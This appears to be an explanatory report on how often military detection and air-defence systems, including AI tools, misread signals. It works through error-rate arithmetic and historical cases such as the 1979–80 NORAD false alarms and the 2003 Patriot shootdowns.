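# How often AI-assisted military systems misread signals: incident records and frequency estimates

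## What is a misread signal, and what does a rate of them measure?

Armed forces use automated systems to detect missiles, aircraft, vehicles and people, and to judge which are threats. Sometimes a warning satellite reports solar glare as a missile launch, or an air-defence computer labels an airliner as a fighter. *Misread signal* is an umbrella term for errors in which an input is misidentified, whether the fault lies in the system or in the people and data around it.

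It is hard to say how often these systems misread signals, because the same system with the same faults can look excellent or dreadful depending on what the number of misreadings is divided by.

Four kinds of system matter here. The warning computers of the Cold War followed fixed rules written by engineers, and they have the longest public record. Automated air-defence systems track and classify objects in the sky, and in some modes fire on them. Computer vision software picks out objects in drone and satellite images. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the most recent. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the US military's central AI platform, the Maven Smart System, takes in more than 179 data feeds and now includes language models such as Anthropic's Claude.

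### From sensor to action

Suppose an infrared satellite picks up a bright spot over a desert. Software and operators first have to decide whether anything happened, a step engineers call detection. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Peter Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction that sets out the procedure of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. The instruction lists aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites as the background against which a launch has to stand out. If glare looks enough like a rocket plume, the system or its operator may notify the command centres. That is a *false alarm*, a report of a threat when none is present. A *miss* occurs when a real plume is too faint to stand out and no report is sent.

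If the spot is a rocket, the next step is to classify it as an attack, a test or a satellite launch. A *misidentification* puts a real object in the wrong class, such as when a research rocket is taken for an attacking missile. Image software makes the same kind of error. In simulations by the evaluation company Vals, AI models marked ambulances and surrendering soldiers as military targets, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Misses can also occur at this step, when a system classifies a real warhead as a decoy.

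Classification is the harder of the two jobs. Weiner and Rocklin (1994) explained why in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, drawing on two decades of work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Engineers understand the statistics of sensor noise well, but they know much less about how the physical difference between a warhead and a decoy shows up in a measurement. The attacker also tries to make the two look as similar as possible.

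People then assess the alert by comparing it with a second sensor, intelligence and what they would expect that day. They may stop a false alarm, pass it on or wrongly dismiss a real threat. The last stage is action, such as raising the alert level, launching aircraft or carrying out a strike.

An out-of-date record can cause an error at any of these steps, even though the sensor and software may both work as designed. The school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile struck in 2026 stood in a compound that had probably been on a US target list for years, and the reviewers had outdated information, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Autonomous systems have a related weakness. They need field data that match the data from their development and testing, and war makes this difficult, as Holland Michel (2021) pointed out in *Known Unknowns*,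 a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. Such a mismatch is usually called *distribution shift*.

A language model's input may be documents rather than sensor readings. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard report, which the officials who received it treated as regular intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board, with aircraft already in the air, when officials found the error on closer inspection. This account comes from Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarised reporting by CNN. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits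 Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The error arose at the classification stage of the chain; the first round of human assessment missed it, and the second caught it just before the planned boarding.

Sources use different terms for misread signals. The Strategic Command instruction uses "false report", "mission failure" (a miss) and "event mistyping" (a misidentification). Weiner and Rocklin call a warhead taken for a decoy "leakage", and a decoy taken for a warhead a false alarm. Anyone comparing error counts from two sources has to match their terms first.

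### Four outcomes, four rates

A hypothetical system examines 1,000,000 harmless observations and 100 real threats. It wrongly reports 0.1% of the harmless observations as threats and correctly reports 90% of the real threats.

| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reports a threat | 90 correct alerts | 1,000 false alarms | 1,090 |
| System reports nothing | 10 misses | 999,000 correct non-reports | 999,010 |
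| Total | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |

The table has only two classes, so an airliner mistaken for an attacking fighter goes into the same cell as a report caused by noise alone. An attacking fighter mistaken for an airliner counts as a miss.

Four rates come out of it:

- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that the system reports as threats: 1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%.
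- The *detection rate* is the share of real threats that it reports: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- *Precision* is the share of its reports that are correct: 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%.
- The *base rate* is how common real threats are among everything it examines: 100 out of 1,000,100, or about 0.01%.

People who meet this example for the first time tend to balk at the precision. A system that wrongly reports only one harmless observation in a thousand is wrong in eleven of every twelve alerts. The reason is the base rate. Harmless observations outnumber threats ten thousand to one, so a tiny fraction of the harmless ones still swamps nearly all of the threats. Writing *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate:

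precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Better detection therefore barely improves precision. If the system caught all 100 threats, its precision would rise from 8% to 9%, while a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate would raise it to 47%. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) gives a similar example from outside the military, for software that looks for damage to structures in images. Raising detection from 98% to 100% in that example moves precision from 1.92% to 1.96%.

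Precision also depends on how common threats are, even when the software stays the same. If there were 10,000 threats among the million harmless observations, as might happen in a war, the same software would produce 9,000 correct alerts and the same 1,000 false alarms, for a precision of 90%. A precision figure from a month of heavy fighting is therefore a poor guide to precision in a quiet month.

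Overall accuracy, the share of all observations that a system gets right, is misleading here because a system that never reported anything would score 99.99%, higher than the example system's 99.9%.

### The alert threshold

Detection software usually scores how threat-like each input is and reports every input that scores above a chosen value, the *alert threshold*. In Weiner and Rocklin's model, the scores form two bell curves, one for harmless objects and one for threats. Where the curves overlap, no threshold fully separates the two groups. Lowering the threshold makes the software miss fewer threats but report more harmless objects.

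The separation between the curves depends on the sensor and the objects it observes. Weiner and Rocklin measure it with the *k* factor, the distance between the two peaks divided by their common standard deviation. At *k* = 0, the system does no better than chance. A better sensor raises *k*, up to a limit that depends on the objects, and can reduce both kinds of error at once, whereas moving the threshold reduces one kind but increases the other.

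If the example system follows this model, its *k* is about 4.4, and its operators could choose among settings such as these:

| Alert threshold | Threats detected, of 100 | False alarms, of 1,000,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99 | about 20,400 | 0.5% |
| As in the example | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Higher | 54 | 10 | 84% |

Catching nine more threats meant more than 19,000 extra false alarms. Statistics alone can't determine whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, because the answer depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each cause.

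Strategic Command tolerates false reports more for some users than for others. Its instruction leaves "little room for error" in warning of a nuclear attack. For short-range missiles in a theatre of war, where troops have little time to react, it puts speed first and explicitly accepts more false reports. Because of this difference, a false-alarm rate for one kind of warning cannot be used for the other, even though, as Hayes notes, both draw on the same satellites. The instruction also states that no setting eliminates anomalous reports.

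Human reviewers also have thresholds, which can shift with how common targets are. In the experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one version of the task, with targets in 10% of cases, individuals missed more than half of them. Pooling many people's judgements generally reduced errors, but it did not reduce the misses in that condition, which makes sense because a majority vote cannot help much when most voters are wrong. The participants were not officers at a warning post, and the result may not carry over. However, an officer who reviews the example system's alerts sees real threats in 8% of them, which is close to the 10% in that condition.

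### Many weak indicators at once

So far each observation has had one score. Some surveillance systems instead add up small clues about a person, such as places visited, payments and messages, and flag anyone with enough of them. The mathematician Marco Pollanen (2025) showed in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* why requiring many clues does not make false alerts extremely rare.

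His system monitors 1,000 indicators. An innocent person matches each one by chance with probability 0.5%, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15. The probability of matching 15 indicators named in advance is 0.005 to the 15th power, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. But any 15 of the 1,000 will trigger a flag, and there are roughly 7 × 10³² ways to pick 15.

An innocent person matches 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 indicators on average. The number of matches closely follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. With a mean of 5, the probability of 15 or more matches is about 0.0226%, which gives about 226 false alerts in a city of one million innocent people. If ten real targets also lived there and the system found every one, about 4% of its flags would be right.

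Collecting more data makes this worse unless the threshold rises too. If the number of indicators doubles to 2,000, the average innocent person matches 10, and the same threshold of 15 flags more than 83,000 people per million.

Pollanen derives a "lifetime" for such systems from this effect. If the number of indicators grows by a factor γ each year from a starting number *k*, with match probability *p* and a fixed threshold *m*, the system fails after about log(*m*/*kp*)/log γ years. A border system with 100 indicators, a 1% match probability, a threshold of 5 and 50% annual growth in indicators would last about four years. This estimate is generous because the formula gives the time at which the *average* innocent traveller reaches the threshold. On the same model, the system would already flag about 3,700 innocent travellers per million on its first day.

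The calculation assumes that one person's matches are independent of another's and, in the basic model, that each indicator's matches are independent of the other indicators' matches. Real indicators tend to occur together. Someone who works near a suspicious address will also shop and make calls there. This correlation doesn't change the average number of matches, but it makes very high counts more common, so false alerts usually rise. Pollanen checked this on census records of 30,162 people with 15 made-up indicators. At thresholds of 4 to 7, the rule flagged 1.1 to 1.6 times as many people as the independent model predicts, though at 3 and 8 it flagged slightly fewer than predicted.

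Dependence between people has a different effect. A festival or a storm may push thousands of people over the threshold on the same day. Pollanen argues that this raises the chance of at least one false alert, which seems mistaken. If each person's probability stays the same, so does the expected number of false alerts, and clustering them makes days with none more likely. Pollanen also had no operational surveillance data to test the model on, so the 226 is best read as an illustration of the arithmetic rather than the error rate of an actual system.

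### Choosing the denominator

An error rate divides a count of errors by the number of opportunities for error, called the *denominator*. In the earlier example of the system with 1,000 false alarms, we can suppose that the observations cover one year. Staff review all 1,090 alerts and clear 100 of them for strikes, 80 on real threats and 20 on harmless objects.

| Denominator | Rate of error | Question |
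|---|---|---|
| Year | 1,000 false alarms per year | How many false alarms must the staff be ready to handle? |
| Harmless observation | 0.1% | How well does the software leave harmless things alone? |
| Alert | 92% | How far should an officer trust the alert on the screen? |
| Strike | 20% | How often does force fall on the wrong object? |

All four figures are correct, and a spokesman or a critic could pick whichever suits their case. The yearly figure depends on workload, so connecting twice as many sensors would double it with no change in the software. The figure per strike mixes the software's errors with the reviewers' decisions, so it can fall because the software improved or because the reviewers became stricter. None of the four includes the ten misses, which would naturally be divided by the number of real threats, often the hardest number to know.

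Even an error rate per observation depends on what counts as an observation. A radar searching for objects checks millions of small cells of space, and Weiner and Rocklin write that designers therefore often need a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁸ or lower in each cell. Designers would not need so low a probability for telling warheads from decoys, because no attack contains millions of decoys. A search radar that checks ten million cells per sweep, with a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁸ in each, has an error rate of one in a hundred million per cell but raises a false detection in roughly one sweep out of ten.

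The case of the Chinese ship shows that such an error can get as far as a boarding party. It can't be used to calculate an error rate without a count of the intelligence reports that analysts wrote with chatbots that spring. The error could happen in one report out of fifty or one out of fifty thousand.

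## How many false warnings have nuclear early-warning systems produced?

The longest public series of counts comes from NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks on North America. From 1977 to 1983, officers at NORAD and the other US command posts held 999 conference calls about possible missile threats. They went on to a second, more serious conference six times, and never reached the third, which would have brought in the president. The yearly counts do not include what set off each call, so the number of false warnings could be close to 999, or six, or something else.

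### Three conferences and two kinds of sensor

Warning of an attack would normally begin with a satellite detecting the heat of a rocket motor. Minutes later, a ground radar should detect the missile. In the 1970s and 1980s, four command posts monitored the results: NORAD in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the procedure these posts followed. The two senators had investigated two alarms that occurred in June 1980 for the Senate Armed Services Committee.

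- In a *missile display conference*, the duty officers at the four posts compare their data, and NORAD's commander judges whether there is a threat to North America.
- A *threat assessment conference* adds senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and may start steps to protect the forces, such as readying bombers for take-off.
- A *missile attack conference* brings in the president.

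A separate safeguard, which the military calls dual phenomenology, is the rule that satellite and radar should both confirm an attack. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, but it does not produce a missile track on radar. Falling space debris may look like a missile on radar, but it has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, describes confirmation by a second type of sensor as the condition for NORAD to report "high confidence" to the president.

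Waiting for a second detection, as the rule requires, reduces the time left to decide on a response. Marsh estimated that the second detection would come 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. A missile fired from a submarine might land after 12 minutes, and US forces would need at least three minutes to carry out an order to fire back. That leaves zero to 3.5 minutes for all the conferences and the president's decision.

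Officers held three of the four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater list without waiting for a second sensor to confirm the warning. One began with a single radar and two with data that no sensor had produced. In all three cases, the lack of warnings from other sensors helped to end the alarm. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), by contrast, describes the conference as the step that follows confirmation by a second system.

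The rule would have been weaker in a crisis. In the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to their paper, Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear-command researcher Bruce Blair, who said that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three were enough for high confidence. If intelligence already pointed to war, a single false alarm from either satellites or radars could meet that threshold. Blair added that in a crisis NORAD might have treated an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack. The published counts come from years without a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so they cannot show how well the procedure would have worked in one.

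### The yearly counts

Senators Hart and Goldwater reported 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979. In the first half of 1980, there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Marsh later obtained seven years of figures from the Air Force, and those for 1979 match the senators'.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
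|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The routine conferences are a poor measure of error. Some were held because satellites detected heat sources in the atmosphere or on the ground that resembled a launch. Operators kept the alert threshold low to avoid missing a real one. Others were held only because someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor and expected odd readings. Hart and Goldwater do not separate the two kinds.

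The column on possible threats also mixes false alarms with correct detections. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, a display conference was the routine response when sensors detected a foreign missile launch. A Soviet test could therefore add to the count even if every sensor worked and nobody misidentified the missile.

This may also explain part of the sixfold rise from 1977 to 1983. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the Joint Chiefs' criteria for holding a conference. Only the first has much to do with how often sensors misread something, and Marsh did not estimate how much each contributed. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) projected a yearly rate from this column to estimate the risk of war in a crisis. Anyone making such a projection has to decide how much of the rise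 reflects more frequent misreadings.

The zeros in the last column are similarly ambiguous, because fewer threat assessment conferences after 1980 may mean fewer faults, a stricter rule for convening one, or both. Marsh wrote that by 1985 NORAD's commander would probably stop and look for a computer failure if the sensor site did not confirm a launch, whereas a few years earlier the same event had led to a conference.

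These figures don't give a false-positive rate, because calculating one would require the number of harmless heat sources and objects the sensors examined. They do show that officers held about one threat assessment conference for every 37 conferences on possible threats (four compared with 147) in the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater covered.

### A radar track and a Soviet exercise

The first of the four was on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. At 4 a.m. the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use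 the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer considered calling Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, which would make it a misidentification. Two days after the event, however, Odom reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that further investigation had made a falling Soviet object look less probable, and that the software should have recognised one anyway. The senators wrote a year later and may have had better evidence, but they presented none. Odom's first memo also mentions a different radar that had tracked a falling space object with "high confidence" a few weeks earlier, a case that is not among the four.

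On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired real submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The warning computers project a "fan" for each missile, the area where it could land, and one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers held a threat assessment conference, which ended after five minutes, once trackers had established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. By then Strategic Air Command had changed its readiness, and the aircraft from which a president could command a nuclear war had started to move. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought that the officers might have avoided the conference but were prudent to hold it.

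A count of false alarms should exclude this event because the detection was real. But Marsh counts all six threat assessment conferences from 1978 to 1980 as false alarms and writes that in each case the sensor site had no indication of a launch. That cannot be right for March 1980, when the sensors tracked actual missiles, or for October 1979, when the alarm came from the radar site.

### 9 November 1979

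A simulated mass attack appeared on NORAD's live warning screens, and the system automatically sent it to the other command posts. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the next few minutes in a secret memo to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm*.

NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the data were false, and they began the procedure for a mass raid. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who also received some data directly from the sensors, noticed that the data conflicted. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles. The officers judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm, according to Brown.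 The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time until NORAD's assessment as eight minutes.

Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Brown's account is probably more reliable because he was writing in secret within two weeks of the event.

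Press reports blamed the false warning on a technician who had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion. Staff were running attack-simulation software to test NORAD's new computers, and the simulated data crossed into the live display. NORAD could not reproduce the error afterwards, and four months later its commander still did not know whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

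The Air Force had accepted the computer system only that September, although GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, considered it deficient. After the alarm, the Defense Department banned connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. A test facility away from the command post began operating in September 1980.

### 3 and 6 June 1980

The next alarms started with a message that NORAD sent continuously to the other posts to check that the lines were open. It had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. A faulty chip in the equipment that assembled the message began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

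The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the one in Maryland showed 9,000. This lasted six seconds, too short a time for anyone to react. The alarm of 3 June lasted about half an hour. The timeline below follows the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
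|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sends its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200, and the duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| Shortly after | A display shows 220 missiles, all of which have supposedly already landed; the officer convenes a threat assessment conference |
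| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

All four command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected anything and the numbers followed no plausible pattern and differed from post to post. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer convened the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference had its own checklist, and Pacific Command readied its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

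On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and it recurred. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and Maryland's showed 2,020. Programmers had installed a software trap to catch a repeat, but it did not stop the false messages. SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the officers did not escalate beyond a missile display conference.

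NORAD's own screens had stayed clear throughout, because its staff received their data by another route. They had no means of seeing what their equipment was sending to everyone else. The changes that followed dealt with this directly:

- NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounds when it transmits an attack warning.
- New software checked that the message that left the system matched the one that went in.
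- The line-check message no longer had fields for missile numbers.
- SAC's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the bomber crews at any indication of attack, now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first under most conditions.
- The Joint Chiefs redefined the conferences, according to National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from that July.

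GAO later testified that fixing the 46-cent chip and the test procedures and facilities cost over $16 million. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

In one well-known story, Brzezinski reportedly received a 3 a.m. call about 2,200 Soviet missiles and was a minute from waking Carter when he learned it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, so the story adds little to the evidence on either alarm.

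### The faults that nobody logged

NORAD kept no records of false messages from its computers and communications equipment before June 1980, so Hart and Goldwater could only report its spokesmen's statement that such messages "may happen two or three times a year".

That missing log matters even though the number of known faults is small, because an error inside the computers was apparently far more likely to escalate than an odd reading from a satellite or radar. The documents describe four computer faults in the 18 months to June 1980, on 9 November, 28 May, 3 June and 6 June. Two of them led to threat assessment conferences. Sensor detections also led to only two, although most of the 147 conferences on possible threats presumably began with a sensor. The difference makes sense, because a computer error could show hundreds of missiles on a screen within seconds.

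The contrast may be exaggerated, because people remember the faults that sent crews to their bombers better than those that vanished from the screen. The 28 May event was not publicly known for over thirty years, until the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012. If there were many more like it, there were more false warnings than reported, but a smaller share of them escalated.

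### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

Public evidence of Soviet and Russian false warnings consists of individual incidents rather than yearly counts. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signaled the launch of five US missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm to his superiors, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with five missiles and ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews, and the rocket resembled a missile from a US submarine. Officers activated the briefcase that President Yeltsin could have used to order a nuclear strike.

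The 1983 case was a false alarm, and the 1995 case was a misidentification. Barrett and colleagues rank the 1983 alarm as roughly equal to a US threat assessment conference and the 1995 alarm as roughly equal to a missile attack conference. No US alarm is known to have reached the level of a missile attack conference.

Forden argues in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that such alarms have twice brought each side close to launching missiles since the late 1970s. Hart and Goldwater denied that this happened in June 1980, and the timeline supports them, since the bombers never left their parking places and senior leaders would have had to make several more decisions before an attack. But the National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that the officers might have reacted more strongly if the same fault had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.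 The record can't show whether he is right, because no such coincidence occurred.

### After 1983

Marsh wrote in March 1985 that no false alarms had occurred since 1980. That September, GAO's congressional testimony *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the earlier false reports but that "the false events have not stopped". Both statements may be true, because Marsh counted an event only if it led to a threat assessment conference. Blair, writing in the early 1990s, also found that the warning system had continued to fail after 1980 without triggering alert measures.

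Congress had recommended quarterly reports on the modernisation of the system, but GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting them. Later releases have added a good deal about individual incidents but less about yearly counts. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), for example, presents records on alarms from 1977 to 1980. When Barrett and colleagues built their model in 2013, they noted how little public data there was and relied on the figures for 1977 to 1983. Requests for documents produce little. According to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning*, most of the agencies asked about the June 1980 alarm denied having any records. The National Archives eventually released 38 pages.

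All of these counts describe computers that followed fixed rules, so they are a weak guide to warning software that uses AI. A system trained on past detections might well be better at recognising sun glare or a falling rocket body. It would not have prevented the alarms of 9 November 1979 or 3 June 1980, when the sensors were right and the false data entered later in the warning system. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made the best-known political commitment on AI and nuclear weapons, affirming that humans should keep control of the decision to use such weapons. That commitment does not limit the use of software to detect and classify possible attacks before the decision is made.

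## How often have air-defence systems mistaken friendly or civilian aircraft for threats?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries engaged eleven targets, two of which were allied aircraft. The error rate was 18% per engagement, about one in 20,000 per flight, or roughly one in a million per observation. Such errors are easier to count than false warnings of a nuclear attack, because hitting the wrong object leaves a wreck and usually prompts an official inquiry.

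### Two aircraft and three rates

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them by how they fly and whether they identify themselves as friendly. In Iraq, the batteries' task was to stop short-range ballistic missiles, though they could also fire in self-defence. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, reviewed their performance. Its full report is secret, but according to the public summary, about 60 Patriot units took part and engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft).

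The Board lists three friendly-fire incidents. Patriots shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in total. In the third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. According to a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the pilot had been alerted that a radar was targeting him and assumed it was Iraqi. Because the pilot made that misidentification, only the first two incidents count as Patriot errors.

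| Denominator | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US units | 11 | 18%, or 1 in 5.5 |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,500 |
| Observations of friendly aircraft | about 2.5 million | 0.00008%, or 1 in 1.2 million |

The last row is a rough estimate. The Board wrote only that the possible observations were "in the millions", and the figure of 2.5 million assumes that each of 60 units observed every flight once. Many flights never came near most of the batteries, which were in eight countries according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). But a radar also checks the same aircraft many times as it passes. The true number could be several times higher or lower.

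The rate per engagement is still more than 200,000 times the rate per observation, and people used different denominators for different purposes. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) recounts that the 18% figure alarmed the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre, who called in human-factors researchers. The Board used the millions of observations to explain how even a very improbable failure could kill someone. The Army's press statement gave the 41,000 sorties and the nine successful intercepts, but no error rate.

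Like precision, the 18% depends on how common real threats are, so it is a poor guide to another war. With 90 missiles instead of nine and the same two errors, the share of wrong engagements would have been about 2%, but the danger to friendly aircraft would have been no smaller. The rate per sortie is closer to what a pilot wants to know, but it includes flights that never came within range of a Patriot. With only two errors, chance alone could have made any of these rates several times higher or lower.

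All three rates also leave out errors that did not end in a launch. A reporter who was with a Patriot battery described operators seeing "spurious targets" that the system identified as incoming ballistic missiles, some of which did not exist. Nobody has published a count of such errors.

### Why the Patriots fired

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading towards them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British inquiry's finding that the computer's criteria for such missiles were far too broad. Engineers had based them on the many types in use worldwide, rather than those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. If the Patriot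 crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A second check, Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), should have caught the error. IFF equipment sends a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. An answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no answer may mean either an enemy or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted query, known as Mode 4. The inquiry thought the most likely reason was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, and it found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission.

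The battery could not use the simpler Mode 1 query because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, which may be why it never received them. The inquiry listed the missing codes as one of eight contributory factors, though they might not have helped if the transponder had lost all power.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A count of incidents by cause would therefore list this one under aircraft equipment if it relied on the American finding, but under at least classification software, training and communications if it relied on the British one.

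The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes CENTCOM's findings on the loss of the F/A-18. One battery mistook the jet for a ballistic missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. The reports reinforced one another, and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

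Nuclear warning officers also look for a second detection, but from a different kind of sensor. Two Patriot radars with similar software are a much weaker check, because if one misreads a flight path, the other may well misread it too. Two batteries and a command centre each misidentified the jet, so a strict error rate per observation should count this single shootdown as at least three errors.

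The Army could have known about the weaknesses behind both shootdowns. Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The Board also found that batteries had poor links to other radars and aircraft and operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. This approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

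According to Hawley, operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Later upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews' training did not cover it. He concluded that the crews had been prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but he placed much of the blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

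### What the equipment showed and what the crews believed

In the Tornado case, the crew believed what the screen showed, and the screen was wrong. Three other shootdowns went differently.

| Shootdown | What the equipment showed | What the crew believed | What was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | An Iranian fighter descending to attack | Iran Air flight 655 |
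| Iranian Tor battery, 2020 | An object approaching Tehran | A cruise missile | Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, leaving Tehran |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Unknown contacts | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Two US Navy jets returning to their carrier |

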